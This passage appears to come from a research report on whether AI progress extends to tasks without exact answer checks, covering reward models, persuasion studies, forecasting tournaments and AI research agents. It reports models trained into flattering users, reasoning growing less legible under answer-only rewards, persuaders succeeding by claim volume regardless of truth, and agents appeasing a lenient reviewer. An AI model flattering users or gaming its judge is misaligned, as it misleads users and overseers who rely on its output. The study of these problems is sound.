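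Models do worse on other kinds of work. METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged an agent's work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, and puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. But performance can be low and still be improving, and METR has found similar exponential growth in several other fields.

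*A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast from before GPT-5, predicted that reinforcement learning would not "meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". The rise in the Capabilities Index since then does little to test that prediction, because the index is based mostly on tests whose answers are easy to verify.

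## Does progress extend to questions whose answers cannot be checked?

Scores are rising on questions that a computer can check, but there could still be a human ceiling on other questions. On this view, models will pass people in mathematics and programming but level off near human level where only a person or another model can judge the answers. This view rests on Silver and Sutton's argument that a system cannot learn to give answers better than its judge can recognise.

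### From exact checks to opinion

Tasks differ in how anyone finds out whether an answer is good:

| How the answer is checked | Examples | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| A computer checks it exactly | Proofs, programs with tests | Seconds |
| People's reactions show whether it worked | Persuasion, fundraising | Minutes |
| The event happens or does not | Forecasts | Weeks to decades |
| An experiment tests it, at a cost | Biology, new materials | Days to years |
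| Somebody gives an opinion | Philosophy, taste, choice of research question | No final check |

The speed and cost of checking matter because reinforcement learning needs many checks. Suppose a developer wants a model to make eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems. A program that checks one answer per second would finish in a little over two hours. Laboratory experiments at $1,000 each would cost $8 million. Forecasts are cheap to score, but if the events are three months away, the developer has to wait that long for the first reward. Chance also makes that reward noisy, because about three in ten events that are rightly given a 70% chance will still not happen.

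Many jobs combine several kinds of task. A research project involves writing code that a computer can test, running experiments that cost money, and choosing a question, which only other researchers can judge. A model could be superhuman at writing the code but poor at choosing the question.

### Training on opinions

Where there is only opinion to go on, developers turn it into a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers and choose the better one. A separate network, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that

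P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Developers also pay specialists, such as doctors and lawyers, to write example answers and scoring guides. A guide for a legal memo might give two points for citing the right statute and one for stating the best counterargument. A language model then scores answers against the guide, so developers can cheaply apply an expert's judgement to a huge number of them. But a memo could earn every point and still give bad advice, because the guide covers only what the expert thought to include.

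Training can turn a slight bias in the judge into a constant habit. Suppose a user says something false, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user (A) to one that corrects the mistake (B). The formula then gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training is

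new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

If the model originally gave the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, training turns a 60 to 40 split among raters into odds of about 58 to 1, so the trained model agrees with the user 98% of the time.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written flattering answer above a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI later said that changes to the training rewards, including one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

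A reward model can also be unreliable when people disagree. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 human judgements of model-written answers to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each example. Reward models and language-model judges matched the human ratings less well where people's tastes differed, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. A single score hides such differences. If 13 of 25 readers prefer plain poems and 12 prefer ornate ones, training on the majority view can produce plain poems for everyone.

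Even an exact check of a final answer doesn't cover the reasoning behind it. In the puzzle experiments by Yu and colleagues, training rewarded only final answers. Another model tried to reach the same answers from the written reasoning without seeing the questions, and on 17 of the 40 kinds of puzzle it became less able to do so as training went on. A similar decline would be a serious loss in philosophy and law, where the reasoning is much of what a reader wants.

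### Persuasion

Success at persuasion depends on people's opinions, which can be measured by asking them what they think before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader, then rated their agreement again.

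The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

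The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut its factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

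These results contradict the narrower claim in its simplest form, because the AI beat experts at a task where people decide who wins. But the total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether participants thought the persuader had made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Rewarding a model for changing people's minds would therefore do little to encourage truthful claims.

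The effects also faded among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A reward measured right after the conversation would miss most of this decline.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasts can't be checked when people make them, but events eventually settle most of them. One common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

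q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p = q, so forecasters do best by giving the probability they believe.

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with professional forecasters on the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter. It uses a different scoring rule and combines the forecasts of ten leading bots into one team forecast and those of the professionals into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

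| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The bots had nearly closed the gap by spring 2026, although the scores in mid-2025 could have suggested that they had stopped catching up. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the latest difference, 0.26 points, is far from statistically significant. If scores kept varying as much as they did in summer 2026, Metaculus would need almost 600 times as many questions to show that such a small gap was real. Four of the ten individual professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

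AI systems also came first, second and fifth in a Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen warns in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such wins are more like exhibition results than results from strict head-to-head contests. He thinks models have worse judgement than people but make up for it by doing a week's research in half an hour. If he is right, forecasting bots have caught up with experts mainly by handling more information, as the AI persuaders did.

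The claim that AI has matched the very best forecasters is weaker. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records, but those people last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to this "frozen human baseline", though it has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions. On some questions, systems also receive the current price from a prediction market, which already combines many people's forecasts. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous analysis by Dominus (2026), finds that no entrant, including the human superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price by August.

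Testing systems on past events gives developers faster but less reliable feedback. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system with an average Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 already settled questions, compared with 0.0952 for a human crowd. The system's lead depended on a statistical correction that nobody had applied to the crowd's forecasts. Without it, the system scored 0.0999. Such tests can also leak the answer, for example if a system retrieves an article written after the event.

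Some of the most useful forecasts can never be scored directly. A city might want to know how crime would change if it cut its police budget, but only one of the two possible futures will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute is now testing models on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same position with a single change, which lets them check conditional forecasts. Success in the game may not carry over to public policy.

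### Open-ended research

AI research combines engineering that a computer can check with decisions that it can't. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. Working as an agent, Claude had six days for each question, with $3,000 of model credit and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference submissions.

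The agents did almost all the engineering without human help. They repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. The graders gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They considered the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both used less than half of their model credit.

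The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which noticed many of the flaws that the human graders later criticised. In 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than designing a better study.

This could be a generation-verification gap that developers could use for training, since the reviewer seemed better at recognising bad research than the agents were at producing good research. But both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer would have accepted a good one. The reviewer was also too generous, mostly rating the papers as weak rejections, and one external AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Training agents against a lenient reviewer might produce papers that it rates more highly but that are no better.

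The experiment is good evidence that engineering skill does not guarantee research judgement, but it covers only two questions. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one question produced most of the same failures, but more capable models have appeared since. A low score at one time also does not show a plateau. In earlier trials without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the graders, so better reasoning did improve the work.

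### Do models all have the same taste?

In creative work, there is no outside check on quality. Jiang and colleagues tested whether models also lack variety in their answers by giving 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collecting 50 answers from each model to each request. They used software to convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river.

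Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers make the models look more alike than they are. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of about 0.11, which makes 0.8 seem extreme. But answers to the same request have a similarity of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, because they share topic, style and approximate length. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs with different ideas exceed 0.8, compared with about 61% of all same-request pairs in a test by Jiang and colleagues. Some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

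Neither study can show that models are less varied than people. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might repeat it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that most participants had used a language model to write them.

Different instructions can make the answers more varied. Instructions to use startling imagery or avoid the most obvious metaphor reduced the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. A lack of variety makes further progress harder, because a judge can only reward an unusual idea if a model produces one. It is not itself a plateau in quality, since 50 similar poems could all be excellent.

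### Could models improve through argument and slow feedback?

People also make progress without an exact check. Philosophers find counterexamples to one another's theories, and scientists slowly learn which ideas lead to useful results. Their judgements can be very unreliable in the short term. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a field can advance despite such unreliable judgements, the lack of an exact check does not by itself imply that AI progress will plateau.

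Models could use some of the same methods. One could propose an argument and another could attack it, with rewards for objections that lead to a better answer. Yu and colleagues took a simpler step in this direction. They rewarded a model for correct answers and also for reasoning that another model could follow and that affected its final answer. The reasoning improved, and the model was as accurate as when only correct answers were rewarded. But the test used puzzles with known answers. On an open question, two models trained on similar text might miss the same error, or agree on a view that is consistent but false.

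Another possibility is that skills learned in mathematics and programming will carry over to questions whose answers cannot be checked. Forecasting gives some support for this, because the bots use general-purpose language models rather than models trained for each subject. But those models learned from much more than mathematics and code, so their success does not show which part of the training helped. A direct test would have experts grade the same model's work on open questions before and after training in mathematics and programming, without knowing which version wrote it. The studies of persuasion, forecasting and research did not make this comparison.

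Slow feedback works best where the outcomes of past cases are known. Forecasting companies can test a bot on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand, then change its instructions and see whether its prediction improves. This is much harder in philosophy, because philosophers still disagree about which decades-old arguments were right.
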